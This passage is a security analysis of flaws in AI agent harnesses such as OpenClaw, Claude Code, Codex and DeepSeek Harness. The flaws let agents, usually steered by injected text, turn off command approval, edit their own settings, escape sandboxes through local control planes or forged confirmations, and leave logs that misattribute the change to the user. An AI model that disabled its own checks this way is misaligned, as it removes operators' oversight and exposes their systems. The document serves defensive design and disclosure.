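OSV's *GHSA-v3qc-wrwx-j3pw* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenClaw, which can require a person to approve commands before an agent runs them. (OSV is a public database of flaws in open-source software, and GHSA numbers identify GitHub security advisories.) The agent could also change OpenClaw's configuration, including the approval setting, so it could turn approval off without telling anyone. This was a flaw in the design of OpenClaw's authorisation, because it let the agent make a change that only the operator should have been able to make.

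The advisory rated this flaw as high severity, with a CVSS score of 8.2. The flaw affected versions up to 2026.3.24, and OpenClaw fixed it in 2026.3.28. The maintainers recorded that they were treating the report as a real vulnerability rather than closing it under their trust model. They could presumably have argued that anyone who runs an agent has chosen to trust it. The flaw received a CVE number on 23 April, listed in OSV's *CVE-2026-41349* (2026).

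The first advisory does not describe the code change, but the next two describe a guard that blocked the agent from changing certain settings. On 25 April, OSV's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* (2026) listed settings that the guard did not protect, including the sandbox policy, the choice of plugins, the gateway's login and encryption, the outside tool servers the agent connected to, and limits on file access. An agent acting on injected text could make lasting changes to any of these if it had access to the tool for managing the gateway, which OpenClaw reserved for the owner. The advisory scored this flaw, CVE-2026-45001, at 6.0 (medium).

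OpenClaw's fix, in version 2026.4.20, extended the guard to more settings. It also covered indirect changes, made either by overriding a general setting for a single agent or by editing one entry inside a list. Blocking changes to the general sandbox setting does little good if the agent can write an exception for itself, so the guard has to recognise every sensitive setting and every way of changing it.

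The third advisory, OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026), followed on 5 May and attributed the guard's repeated gaps to a denylist that developers maintained by hand and that had not kept up as the configuration grew. The agent could still change settings that affected command execution, network traffic, credential forwarding and the operator's policies, and these changes could survive a restart. The advisory scored the flaw 8.8, and the corresponding CVE record, OSV's *CVE-2026-45006* (2026), classes it as an incomplete denylist.

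In version 2026.4.23, OpenClaw replaced the denylist with an allowlist. The agent could change only a few settings for its prompts, its models, and how it responds to mentions in chats. OpenClaw rejected any other change before it reached the part of the gateway that writes the configuration.

### What each kind of list leaves exposed

Omissions from a denylist tend to go unnoticed, and they add up quickly. Suppose a product has 200 settings, 30 sensitive and 170 harmless. The developers could write a denylist naming the 30 or an allowlist naming the 170. On the first day, either list would let the agent change only the 170 harmless settings.

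The next release adds 10 sensitive settings, and nobody updates the list. The product now has 210 settings, 40 of them sensitive. The table also includes a narrow allowlist of 20 harmless settings, which is closer to what OpenClaw adopted.

| Guard | Settings the agent can change | Sensitive settings exposed | Harmless settings refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denylist of 30 | 180 | 10 | 0 |
| Allowlist of 170 | 170 | 0 | 0 |
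| Allowlist of 20 | 20 | 0 | 150 |

The outdated denylist exposes a quarter of the sensitive settings. After two more releases like this one, it would expose 30 of 60, or half.

The drawback of the allowlists is that they block some harmless settings. If the release had also added 20 harmless settings, both allowlists would have blocked those until somebody listed them. The narrow allowlist is the less convenient of the two, because users have to change the other 150 harmless settings by hand. Developers may still prefer it, because they only have to check that 20 settings are safe, rather than 170.

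OpenClaw's users seem to have run into this drawback. The release notes for OpenClaw *v2026.8.1* list a fix that added default-model changes to the allowlist and made OpenClaw explain why it had refused a protected change. A developer can solve this kind of problem fairly easily by adding one entry to the list.

An allowlist doesn't protect against bad judgement, though. If the developers had mistaken 3 of the original 30 sensitive settings for harmless ones, the denylist and the broad allowlist would both have exposed those 3. Some settings are also hard to classify. Prompt settings look harmless next to a sandbox policy, but they influence everything the agent does later. And a setting can become sensitive after the developers approve it. Choosing a model from a fixed menu is fairly safe, but a later version might let the same setting hold the address of any server on the internet.

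Denylists still make sense where nobody could list everything legitimate. OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* describes one for the folders that an operator may share with a sandbox. It blocks system folders and the usual locations of credentials, since the developers can't know in advance which project folders people will need. Settings are different because the developers wrote all of them, so they have the complete list. They could label each new setting as safe or unsafe for agents when they create it, and have their build system reject any setting without a label. That would remove much of the allowlist's inconvenience without bringing back the denylist's fault.

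### How serious the flaws were

OpenClaw rated the 25 April flaw medium because it was a "model-to-operator guard bypass, not a remote unauthenticated gateway compromise". An outsider could not change the gateway's settings just by connecting to it. They had to get a model with the owner's gateway tool to read text they supplied and follow it.

GitLab's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of a company that hosts code, gives the same flaw a high rating of 7.1. Raters produce a CVSS score by answering standard questions, such as whether the attacker needs an account and how much harm results. GitLab's answers are nearly the same as those in OpenClaw's advisory, so the two ratings reflect little disagreement. Both assume an attacker who works over the network without an account and needs a user to do something. The attacker can seriously alter the system and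 slightly disrupt it, but cannot read private data.

The scores differ because GitLab used version 3.1 of the scale and the advisory used version 4.0. Version 4.0 has a separate metric for whether an attack depends on particular conditions in the target system, and the advisory lists this attack as dependent on them. High severity starts at 7.0 in both versions, and only one of the two scores reaches it.

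A second pair of scores supports this explanation. OSV's *CVE-2026-45001* (2026) lists a score from VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, which is again 6.0 under version 4.0. VulnCheck assumed some loss of private data and an attacker who already has limited access and needs nobody else to act. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-45001* (2026) lists 7.1 under version 3.1, based on similar assumptions. Anyone who compares a "medium" flaw with a "high" one should therefore check that both scores come from the same version.

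Raters disagreed about the severity of the 3 April flaw, which let the agent turn off command approval. GitLab's *GHSA-v3qc-wrwx-j3pw* (2026) scores it 6.5, assuming that the attacker is already on the machine and can alter things but not read private data. OpenClaw's advisory also assumes local access but scores it 8.2, partly because it counts serious alterations to other systems as well as to OpenClaw itself. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.3.28* scores it 8.7, assuming that a remote attacker with limited access can read data, alter it and disrupt the system.

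VulnCheck's assumptions are closer to how people use OpenClaw. The agent takes requests through messaging apps, so harmful text can come from someone who isn't at the machine. Once approval is off, the agent can run commands that read files as well as commands that change them. GitLab's lower score would fit an agent that takes instructions only from its owner and reads only the owner's files.

Ratings differ largely because some raters count only the changed setting, while others also count what the agent can do afterwards. Saltzer and Schroeder's reasoning about who can change a list of permitted readers supports counting both. An agent that switches off its sandbox can then read files the sandbox had blocked, even though switching it off disclosed nothing.

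By that standard, 6.0 looks too low for the 25 April flaw, since the settings the guard missed included the sandbox policy. On 5 May, OpenClaw rated the third flaw high even though the gateway tool was reserved for the owner, because under its security model the AI model is untrusted and the guard was the explicit boundary between model and operator. That reasoning also supports a higher rating for the 25 April flaw, which involved the same tool and guard. An operator whose agent reads strangers' text should probably have treated both flaws as high severity. Medium seems fair for an agent that reads nothing from outside.

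These scores are not evidence that anyone used the flaws. According to Exploit Intel, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded no exploitation of the 25 April flaw and judged that attackers could not automate it.

### What an OpenClaw agent can change now

OpenClaw later went further than the allowlist, and by September 2026 the agent's gateway tool had no action for writing configuration. The tool can still read settings and start an update that the owner has requested. Operators can still change the configuration themselves, but an agent has to ask the setup helper for any change.

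The protection this gives depends on what the helper does with the request, which has changed in OpenClaw since the summer. According to OpenClaw's documentation at the end of August, a person had to approve every change that an ordinary agent requested, using a separate interface for operators. Replying "yes" in the chat did not count.

The helper could propose changes to any setting that a user could change, except those on a short denylist, such as stored secrets and the definitions of model providers. This denylist was less risky than the one that failed in the spring, because if the developers forgot a setting, a person would still see the proposed change before it took effect.

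According to OpenClaw's documentation, agents with Full Access no longer needed approval in September, and this was still the default in late November. *Session permission modes* describes four levels of access. A read-only session cannot change files or run commands. A guarded session can change files in its own folder and asks a person about commands that are not on an allowlist. A workspace session has the same file access, but a model reviews the commands and refers them to a person if necessary. A full-access session can reach every file, and nobody reviews its commands. Only administrators can choose that mode for a session.

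Agents with restricted access still need a person's approval for each change to the settings. OpenClaw shows the person a button in the chat where the request arose if the messaging app supports it. Otherwise, the person types a specific approval command. The request expires after ten minutes. If the agent has Full Access, the helper applies any permitted change immediately.

Many installations probably fall into the second group. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, agents can run commands on the host machine without approval unless the operator tightens the default, and OpenClaw can infer Full Access from an agent's existing settings. An agent may therefore be able to get its settings changed even though its gateway tool can't write configuration.

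A sensible argument for OpenClaw's choice is that an agent with Full Access can already run any command on the machine, including one that edits the configuration file. An approval prompt would therefore stop only an agent that used the helper, and it would give users one more prompt to click through without reading.

A saved setting outlasts the task that produced it. If injected text leads an agent to change a setting on Monday, the agent will still be working under that setting on Friday, when nobody remembers the text. A confirmation prompt would at least give the operator a chance to notice the change. It would also catch a well-meaning agent that thought a looser setting would help it finish its work.

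Operators can use one setting either to require approval even under Full Access or to give an agent standing authority to administer OpenClaw. That authority is one of the most powerful permissions in the product because it can extend to changes that let the agent run code on the host, even if the operator has denied it the tools for running commands directly. The agent cannot broaden this authority unless a human operator does so directly or approves that exact change.

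For agents that handle untrusted content, OpenClaw recommends withholding the gateway tool, along with the tools for scheduling jobs and for starting or messaging other sessions. These agents should not have Full Access either, because it would let them reach the configuration without the gateway tool.

### Settings kept in ordinary files

Removing one tool helps only if the agent has no other way to write the same settings. Most agents keep their settings in ordinary files, and most coding agents can edit files. OpenClaw's documentation warns operators not to give an agent's file tools access to the whole home directory, partly because it contains OpenClaw's own configuration.

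GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant from Microsoft's GitHub, could use its ordinary permission to edit files to change the settings that determined whether it needed user approval. Willison (2025), in *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, recalls how the security researcher Johann Rehberger used prompt injection to make Copilot edit its own settings file and turn off approval for later operations. Microsoft fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-53773, in August 2025. In September, Willison wrote that sensible agents had locked down their ability to modify their own settings.

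Roo Code, a coding agent that runs inside the editor Visual Studio Code, had a similar flaw, CVE-2025-53536. Users could let Roo Code write files without asking, and this permission extended to the editor's settings files. Some of those settings specify programs that the editor runs. An outsider who could influence the agent's instructions could therefore run code on the user's machine, although the user had agreed only to file edits. Version 3.22.6 fixed this by protecting the editor's settings folder.

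A later Roo Code advisory concerned workspace files, which can hold the same kinds of settings but sit outside that folder. The protection did not cover them, so an agent with automatic permission to write files could still change what the editor would run the next time somebody opened the project. As with OpenClaw's denylist, the developers had protected the places they knew about but missed another way to change the same settings. Version 3.26.0 extended the protection to workspace files.

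Agents that share a machine can often change each other's settings, even if they cannot change their own. One product's list of protected files can't prevent this, because other products don't check it. In response, Willison wanted to run such agents in a locked-down container. The operating system's file permissions can also help if the settings file belongs to an account that none of the agents uses, because those permissions apply to every program.

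This works only if somebody sets those permissions correctly. Claude Code lets an administrator impose rules on every user of a computer through a managed settings file. For example, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says administrators can use managed settings to disable auto mode. On Windows, the folder that held this file was open to everyone.

Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber (2026) explain how this happened in *One Writable Folder, Every User Compromised*. Windows has a shared area where programs can keep settings for the whole machine, and by default any user can create folders in it. Each program is supposed to create its own folder there during installation and restrict who can write to it. Claude Code didn't create the folder, and it didn't check who owned the settings file before applying it.

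An ordinary user could therefore create the file that Claude Code treated as the administrator's. The file could contain commands that Claude Code would run at the start of a session, under the account of whoever opened the program next. If that person was an administrator, the ordinary user gained an administrator's powers. The attack required no prompt injection and did not involve the model. An agent running under an ordinary account would have had the same write access as its user.

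Anthropic fixed this flaw, CVE-2026-35603, by moving the file to a folder that ordinary users cannot write to. The change would have broken existing company installations, so Anthropic emailed affected customers first. The researchers tested the new version and confirmed that the fix worked.

They found the same fault in three other coding tools. It was most powerful in OpenAI's Codex CLI, because the shared file could also turn off the sandbox and every approval prompt. As of June 2026, OpenAI had reproduced the problem but had not committed to a fix. Cursor had not formally replied after five months. Google said it would address the Gemini CLI problem in its documentation.

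The researchers work for Cymulate, which sells software that tests for such weaknesses and so has some interest in making them sound alarming. But Anthropic's fix is good evidence that the fault was real. Google's answer has some merit, since a Windows administrator can create the missing folder and restrict it, as Cymulate itself recommends. However, this requires every administrator to read the documentation and act on it, when the installer could have restricted the folder for all of them.

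## Emergency modes and override commands an agent can invoke

Locking an agent's settings does little good if the agent can ask the harness to lift a check. Most coding agents can make this request because sandboxes regularly block legitimate work. In some products the request covers a single command, while in others someone can switch the check off for everything that follows.

### One exception or a standing mode

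Suppose an agent runs 40 commands to build and test a program inside a sandbox with no network access. The twelfth command fails because it has to download a library. An override would let that command run outside the sandbox and keep the other 39 inside. An emergency mode would turn the sandbox off for the twelfth command and for the 28 after it, even though those don't need the network.

| | Override | Emergency mode |
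|---|---|---|
| Scope | One command, which the approver can read first | Every later command, including ones the agent has not written yet |
| Duration | Ends with the command | Lasts until someone turns it off or, in some products, until the session ends |
| Who approves | A person or a reviewing model, each time | Whoever turned the mode on, once |
| What the log can show | The command, the decision and who made it | The switch to the mode, then commands with no decisions attached |

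An override stays this narrow only if the harness ties the approval to one exact command. Otherwise, an agent could get approval for one command and run another. When a person approves a command for another machine paired with OpenClaw, OpenClaw stores the command, its arguments and its working folder with the approval, and rejects the run if any of them changes. If the command runs a script, OpenClaw also tries to detect changes to the script file.

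An override can also lift more limits than the command needs. The download in the example needs one web address, but a command outside the sandbox can use the whole disk and network. Claude Code has a narrower option in auto mode, where a command can include a list of the addresses it needs. The classifier reviews the list with the command, and approval opens those addresses only for that command.

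Some approvals fall between an override and an emergency mode. For example, OpenClaw users can answer an approval prompt with "allow always", which adds an allowlist entry that never expires, though it may cover only one program.

### OpenClaw's elevated mode

Elevated mode lets an OpenClaw agent's shell commands leave the sandbox and run on the host, which is either the machine running the gateway or one paired with it. The sandbox is off by default, and without it commands already run on the host. According to OpenClaw's *Elevated mode*, a user can elevate a single message or the rest of the session, and an operator can make elevation the default. Elevating a single message is still broader than a true override, because one message can lead to dozens of commands.

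OpenClaw's *Exec tool* describes an option that lets the model itself request elevation for a single command. The option is available only if elevated mode is on in the configuration and the person who sent the message is on an allowlist for the messaging app they used. In practice, it stays unavailable until the operator writes that list.

The allowlist checks only who sent the message, so it would still allow a request for elevation prompted by injected text. Entries can also match a display name, which people can change in many apps, so an account identifier is safer.

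An elevated command still has to pass the host's approval rules, but by default OpenClaw runs host commands without asking anyone. An operator who sandboxes an agent, enables elevated mode and keeps the default rules has probably let the agent run commands outside the sandbox without anyone reviewing them.

Under stricter rules, either a person decides whether a command can run, or a reviewing model decides first. The reviewing model can allow a low- or medium-risk command to run once. If it denies three commands in a row, OpenClaw sends the third to a person. OpenClaw also stops the agent from running the approval command through its shell tool, so the agent can't approve its own request that way.

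OpenClaw describes "full", the strongest level of elevated mode, as a break-glass shortcut. It skips approvals only if the configuration and the host's own approvals file both already allow everything without asking, so it removes little beyond one optional check. Operators can require approval for code passed directly to an interpreter such as Python, but full elevation skips the step that looks for such code.

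Elevated mode can't give an agent a shell tool that the operator has denied. OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated* adds that operators can require a sandbox for everyone who holds a particular role. Elevated mode can't move those people's sessions out of the sandbox, and their commands don't run if the sandbox can't start. OpenClaw's earlier documentation didn't describe this limit. The gateway logs calls that the sandbox's tool policy blocked and the rule responsible, which helps an operator notice an agent that keeps trying blocked calls.

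### Claude Code's retry outside the sandbox

Claude Code's sandbox is also off by default, and it covers only shell commands. According to Anthropic's documentation, when a command fails inside the sandbox, the model analyses the failure and may retry the command outside. If the sandbox blocked a network connection, the harness gives the model the blocked address. The model therefore initiates the request to run outside the sandbox itself, right after a command has failed.

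The permission mode determines who decides whether a command can be retried outside the sandbox. In manual mode, and in the mode that accepts file edits automatically, the user sees a prompt that labels the command as unsandboxed. In auto mode, the classifier judges it. A mode that never prompts the user blocks the retry. The mode that bypasses permissions runs it without a prompt, so the sandbox contains a command only until the model retries it.

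A rule that lets a program run without a prompt also approves a retry of that program outside the sandbox. Users who wrote the rule because the sandbox would contain the program may not expect this. They can add a second rule that forces a prompt whenever the model retries a Bash command outside the sandbox. The second rule overrides the first and works even in the mode that bypasses permissions.

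Administrators can remove the retry for everyone through managed settings. In what Anthropic calls strict sandbox mode, Claude Code ignores the model's request to leave the sandbox, but commands that a person types at Claude Code's shell prompt normally still run outside the sandbox.

Even in strict mode, commands that users have exempted in their own settings still run outside the sandbox. Anthropic warns that if an exemption covers a script in the working folder, Claude can edit the script and then run it outside the sandbox. Claude Code also runs commands without a sandbox if the sandbox can't start, unless the administrator changes a second setting to make the program exit instead.

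Before version 2.1.285, a project's settings file could turn the retry back on for a user who had turned it off in their own settings. The fault was in the order of precedence, which let files from a downloaded project override the settings of the person who opened it. Anthropic changed the order, so if the user or the administrator turns the retry off, it now stays off regardless of the project's file.

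### How Codex asks for wider access

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally starts with write access to the current project and no network access, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The model can request to run a command outside these limits. Since March 2026, it has also been able to request extra permissions partway through a task. Mousseau's *core-agent-ide/codex-rs/protocol* (2026), a copy of part of Codex's source code, describes a tool that sends this request to the program the user is working in, which returns the permissions the user approved. If the model requests network access and access to a second folder, the user can grant only the folder.

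By default the user decides whether to approve requests, but they can instead hand eligible ones to a separate reviewer agent. The reviewer allows low- and medium-risk actions where the policy permits them and denies critical ones. High-risk actions need enough authorisation from the user. If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't run.

OpenAI keeps the reviewer separate because it optimises the main agent to complete the user's task, which "creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as just another obstacle". That is a good reason not to let the agent approve its own requests, but the reviewer is also a model and will sometimes approve things it shouldn't, as Anthropic's classifier did.

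An operator can turn off Codex's approval prompts and keep its sandbox, in which case Codex works within the sandbox's limits and cannot ask anyone to extend them. Full access removes both the sandbox and the approvals, which makes it an emergency mode. A person selects it at launch or in the configuration. Organisations can prohibit it, and OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* shows that the company's own managed settings allow only the read-only mode and the mode that limits writing to the workspace.

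Codex can log each approval decision and whether it came from the user or from the configuration. It can also log which sandbox and approval policy applied when a conversation began. A reviewer could use these records to distinguish commands that a person approved from commands that didn't need approval, but Codex exports them only if the operator turns exporting on.

### The OpenHarness command flaws

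OpenClaw, Claude Code and Codex all let a person give commands that the agent should not be able to give. A harness that accepts such commands over chat has to check who sent them. OpenHarness, an open-source agent harness, failed to check this in several cases that became public in 2026.

VulnCheck's *OpenHarness Remote Administrative Command Injection via Gateway Handler* describes the first flaw, which let anyone with access to the chat run administrative commands remotely. One of these commands switched a running agent to a fully automatic permission mode without requiring the operator's approval. The software that received chat messages did not properly separate commands meant for the person at the machine from those safe to accept from elsewhere.

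OSV's *CVE-2026-40502* (2026) gives the flaw's publication date as 16 April. The title calls it command injection, but VulnCheck classes it as missing authorisation, which fits better because OpenHarness accepted a genuine command from someone who wasn't authorised to use it.

VulnCheck scores the flaw 8.7 under CVSS 4.0, assuming an attacker with ordinary access who can then read, alter and disrupt the system. releasealert.dev lists it at 8.8, the score for the same assumptions under CVSS 3.1. Both scores seem fair, because a fully automatic mode removes the approvals that would have limited the attacker's later requests.

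Commands that install and enable plugins were open to remote participants in the same way (CVE-2026-6819). Installing a plugin may be harder to undo than changing the permission mode. An operator can switch the mode back once they notice the change, but a plugin can bring in new code and stays until somebody removes it.

OpenHarness's developers dealt with this class of flaw by marking commands as local-only. A single check in the software that receives chat messages now rejects any marked command from a remote sender. This protection depends on the harness correctly identifying where a command came from, which DeepSeek Harness failed to do.

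The developers still have to remember to mark each command. VulnCheck's *OpenHarness* describes two commands that lacked the marking in versions up to 0.1.9 (CVE-2026-56696). The commands save text about software issues and comments on code changes, so the developers probably did not think of them as administrative. But OpenHarness later adds the saved text to the system prompt, the standing instructions it gives the model. A remote participant could therefore influence the agent's behavior long after the chat ended.

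VulnCheck scores this flaw 5.3, assuming that it exposes and alters only a little data. That score seems too low for an agent with broad permissions, because it leaves out what the agent might do under the altered instructions. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-56696* advised operators to restrict the two commands to trusted users until an official fix appeared.

The marking works as a denylist, so it has the same weakness as OpenClaw's early guard on settings. An allowlist of commands safe to accept from chat would have blocked these two unless someone had added them.

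Some commands need a finer distinction than local or remote. An operator who is away from the machine may urgently want to tighten the permission mode, but the same command can also loosen it. OpenClaw's *Policy as code* describes a check that considers the access requested as well as the command, so a request for full access requires administrator rights even if other users can use the same command to select safer modes.

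### Whether an agent should have an override at all

Strangers in a chat clearly should not control the permission mode, but it is less clear whether the agent should be able to ask for an exception.

The argument for letting an agent request an override is that sandboxes block a good deal of legitimate work. In Claude Code, Docker doesn't run inside the sandbox, and most database drivers can't connect from it. Merging two versions of a program can fail because the sandbox protects a file that has to change. Without an override, users have to run these commands by hand, and some will get tired of this and turn the sandbox off altogether, which is clearly worse than exempting a single command.

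It is unclear how many users would turn the sandbox off, and much of the blocked work doesn't require leaving it. If a tool needs one more folder or web address, the user can add it to what the sandbox allows. OpenAI similarly advises Codex users who need different limits to adjust the defaults instead of relying on one-off exceptions. That makes sense for access the agent needs every day, but a one-off exception is better for access it needs twice a year, because a changed default leaves the access in place all year.

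One argument against overrides is that the user may approve a request they should refuse. The agent requests an override when it is stuck, and the same model that is working on the task writes the explanation the user reads. If injected text prompted the request, the explanation may look as reasonable as one for a legitimate request. The user may also have approved so many prompts that they barely read this one.

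An override is easiest to defend when a person is present and understands the command, the agent works mainly on the operator's own material, and a mistake would be easy to reverse. A developer at the keyboard updating their own code often meets these conditions. Even then, removing the override causes fairly little inconvenience, because the developer can run the blocked command in another window.

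Agents that run unattended or read strangers' text rarely meet the conditions for keeping an override. With nobody present, either another model decides whether to use it or no one does. Operators of such agents should usually remove the override and accept that some tasks will fail overnight. Removing it is more disruptive for someone who manages an agent from their phone, since a blocked task may have to wait until they get back to the machine. They might reasonably keep the override if they can approve each command from the phone, through a channel the agent can't use.

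None of this supports letting an agent turn on an emergency mode. When an agent's work is blocked, an exception for the command that failed is justified, but the agent has no comparable need to lift the limits on commands it hasn't written yet.

A person may have a good reason to turn such a mode on. OpenAI suggests giving Codex full access inside a container, a closed-off environment for running programs, if the container is the intended boundary. The company warns that a malicious project could still steal anything in the container, including Codex's credentials, and advises doing this only with trusted projects.

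### Choosing the scope, duration and default

If an agent can request an override, each approval should cover only one exact command and lift as few restrictions as possible. If the product also needs an emergency mode, a person should have to turn it on through a route the agent can't use, such as a launch option on a machine where the agent has no shell outside its sandbox.

The length of a one-session limit depends on the product. A terminal session usually ends when the user closes the window, while a conversation in a messaging app can stay open for weeks. For an agent in a messaging app, a fixed number of minutes or actions would be a clearer limit.

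Permanent exceptions belong in settings that the agent can't write, where an administrator can review them together. Creating one should also take some effort. When Claude Code asks about a new web address, the same prompt has options to allow it for the current session or for future sessions as well, so a hurried user could easily pick the permanent one.

OpenClaw's elevated mode is off until an operator permits it, whereas Claude Code's retry is available by default once the sandbox is on, unless someone removes it. Claude Code's default is reasonable in manual mode, where a person answers each request. It is much harder to defend in the mode that bypasses permissions, where the retry runs without anyone seeing it.

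A better default would allow the override only when someone can answer an approval request. Claude Code's never-ask mode already does this by blocking the retry. When no approval interface is reachable, OpenClaw's default is also to block commands that need approval.

Designers also have to decide what happens when the sandbox fails to start. By default, Claude Code then runs commands without it, in effect entering an emergency mode that nobody turned on. OpenClaw's shell tool rejects a command if the call explicitly specifies a sandbox and none is running. Refusing is the safer default, provided the error message includes instructions for fixing the sandbox.

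## Checking that a person, not the agent, is asking

If only a person may turn on an emergency mode, the harness has to distinguish a person's request from the agent's. The usual signs that a request comes from an administrator aren't enough, because an agent's requests from the administrator's computer often have the same signs.

### Why the usual signs fail

Many developer tools have no login because they accept connections only over *loopback*, a connection that only programs on the same computer can use. An agent's commands run on that computer, so they can connect too. They also run under the administrator's account, so checking the account does little to distinguish the agent from a person.

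A messaging app can usually confirm which account sent a message, which keeps strangers out. But the agent writes in the same conversation, and some people let an agent send messages from their account, so a typed "yes" could come from either the person or the agent.

A token shows only that the sender has a copy of it. Administrators often leave tokens in settings files or in environment variables, values that a program passes to the programs it starts. An agent can usually read both.

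### How DeepSeek Harness let an agent switch off its sandbox

DeepSeek Harness relied on requests coming from the same machine. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek released it in August 2026 as an open-source harness for coding agents. Developers run it on their own computers and control it from a browser page, which sends commands to a control plane on the same machine. According to OX Research, the security firm that found the flaw, more than 215,000 GitHub users starred the project within weeks.

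The harness ran the agent's shell commands in a sandbox that limited only where they could write. The Hacker News' *DeepSeek Harness Flaw Let AI Agents Disable Their Own File Sandbox* (2026) quotes the tool's reference manual, which said that writes stayed inside the workspace and temporary folders while "reads and network access are not confined." The agent could therefore connect to other programs on the machine, including the harness's control plane. The harness also gave the agent's shell the control plane's address and the current session's identifier, so the agent didn't have to search for it.

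The control plane had no login. It accepted or rejected each request based on the Host header, a line in which the sender names the machine it is trying to contact. If the header named the local machine, or another machine the developer had listed as trusted, the control plane accepted the request without checking where the connection came from.

The check was meant to block requests from malicious websites, which can sometimes trick a visitor's browser into sending requests to programs on the visitor's own computer. The browser itself puts the website's name in the Host header, so the control plane would reject such a request. But programs other than browsers can put anything in the header. The developers seem to have known that the check didn't establish who was asking, since the code includes a comment that it "is not an auth layer."

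The approval system didn't stop the agent either. The harness required approval only when a command requested wider access than its session already had. The agent contacted the control plane, an interface meant for the developer, with an ordinary shell command that requested no extra access for itself, so it ran without a prompt. That command switched the session to an emergency mode called danger-full-access and turned approval prompts off. Every later command then ran outside the sandbox without a prompt.

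All of this worked with the default settings. An attacker only had to get the agent to read their text and act on it, without needing credentials or a connection to the machine.

To check that the sandbox had been working, OX created two sessions on one machine with the same default settings. In one, the agent's shell first made the call that lifted the limits. OX then gave both sessions the same command, which wrote to a folder outside the workspace. The command succeeded in the session that had made the call, and the sandbox blocked it in the other. This rules out that the sandbox was broken or had never been on. The test doesn't measure how often injected text would lead a model to make the call, which depends on the model.

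The session log contained no approval request. It recorded the policy change but wrongly listed the user as the source, even though nobody had tampered with the log. A developer who read it later would have concluded that they had turned the sandbox off themselves.

### What the fix had to do

OX confirmed the flaw on 24 August 2026 and reported it the same day to VulnCheck, which assigned the CVE number. DeepSeek released a fix three days later, in version 0.1.2-alpha.1. OX retested that version on 30 August and confirmed that the flaw was fixed. VulnCheck published the record on 8 September, so users had twelve days to update before the details became public. OSV lists four affected releases, the last of them 0.1.1-rc.2. According to The Hacker News, people who install the tool through npm, a package service for JavaScript, need version 0.1.2-alpha.2 or later.

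VulnCheck's *DeepSeek Harness < 0.1.2-alpha.1 Authentication Bypass via Host Header Spoofing* rates the flaw's severity 9.4 and classes it as reliance on untrusted inputs in a security decision. It faults the control plane for checking the header instead of the connection's true origin. That criticism concerns a second way to exploit the flaw, which didn't need the agent's cooperation. The tool refused direct connections from other machines, but some developers forward local ports to work remotely. An outsider who could reach a forwarded port could claim to be local, take control of the agent and download every stored conversation.

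Checking the true origin would not have stopped the agent, though, because its request came from the same machine. It might not have stopped every outsider either, since connections through a tunnel often look local. OX reports that the new version works but doesn't describe what DeepSeek changed. A complete fix has to require something the agent doesn't have for access to the control plane, or stop the sandbox from connecting to it, and preferably both. A password stored in an ordinary file would not have been enough, because the sandbox let the agent read files.

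The 9.4 rating seems fair. It assumes an attacker without an account who can seriously damage the harness and other systems. The developer's access may include cloud credentials and keys to other machines, and the sandbox was there to limit what an outsider could do with that access through the agent.

### AutoGen Studio and the agent's browser

In June 2026, Microsoft described a similar flaw in AutoGen Studio, its tool for trying out teams of agents built with Microsoft Research's AutoGen framework. A development version included a local interface that started tool servers, helper programs that give agents extra abilities. If an agent on the same machine opened an attacker's web page, a script on the page could connect to that interface and make it start a program of the attacker's choice under the developer's account. Microsoft's researchers demonstrated this by opening the calculator.

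Three faults combined to allow it:

- The interface accepted any connection that gave the local machine as its origin. This is a reasonable defence when a person visits a malicious site, because their browser reports the site's address. Microsoft found that a page opened by the agent's own browser got past it.
- AutoGen Studio's login check skipped this interface because the developers had intended the interface to do its own checking, which it never did. A developer who turned on a login protected other parts of the tool but not this one.
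- The interface ran whatever program the connection specified, with no allowlist.

In DeepSeek Harness, the model had to run a command that injected text had suggested. In AutoGen Studio, the model only had to open a web page, which is a browsing agent's normal work, and the script carried out the rest of the attack. Even a model that never followed injected instructions would have given the attacker access this way, so better training against prompt injection can't replace a proper check on the control plane.

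The maintainers fixed two of the faults directly. The server now stores the program's details before the connection opens and refuses any connection whose identifier it doesn't recognise, so a script can no longer name a program in its connection request. The interface also now goes through the normal login check, but this helps only if the developer has chosen a login method other than "none".

Far fewer people were at risk than with DeepSeek Harness. The faulty code never appeared in a packaged release, so it affected only developers who built the tool from source during a limited period.

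Microsoft advises developers to require a login on sensitive local interfaces and to run a browsing agent under a different identity from the developer's, such as a separate operating-system account, a container or a virtual machine. A separate account can keep the agent from reading the developer's files, including any password it could use to log in to those interfaces. The account alone doesn't stop the agent from connecting to a local port, because every account on a machine can usually do so. A container can also block the connection if the operator configures its network that way.

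### A human approval that an attacker could forge

Google (2025) added a confirmation flow to version 1.14.0 of its Agent Development Kit, a toolkit for building agents. The flow let developers require a person's agreement before a tool ran. The kit recorded these confirmations in the session history along with the other events of the conversation.

According to NVD's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, an attacker who could insert events into that history could forge a confirmation and run tools without authorisation. The kit had failed to check three things:

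- whether the tool belonged to the agent that was running it
- whether the tool needed confirmation at all
- whether the details in the confirmation matched the original request in the history

Suppose a shop's agent asks to refund a customer £20 and the manager agrees. A safe system would let the agent make that £20 refund and nothing else. Without the third check, the system might accept a confirmation for £2,000, and without the first, it might accept one for a tool that belongs to the shop's payroll agent.

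Google scored the flaw 9.3, assuming that the attacker needs no account and no help from a user. That score seems about right if outsiders can add events to the history, but too high if only the application's own server can.

OSV's *CVE-2026-18236* (2026) gives 2.5.0 as the fixed version and lists affected versions back to 0.1.0. Google added the confirmation flow only in 1.14.0, so versions before that probably don't have this flaw. Neither record describes the code change, but the three missing checks indicate what a fix needed to add. The third check ties an approval to a particular action, as OpenClaw does for commands on paired machines.

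The session history was unreliable evidence of a person's approval because it also held material from other sources. Even with all three checks, a developer should make sure that only the approval interface can write a confirmation.

### NIST's rules for people who are locked out

Customers who are locked out of an online account often recover access through a support desk, and some companies now use AI assistants for this work. The assistant's problem differs from a coding harness's because the customer has lost the password or device that would normally identify them. A genuine owner and a thief may both offer only an account name and an explanation of how they were locked out.

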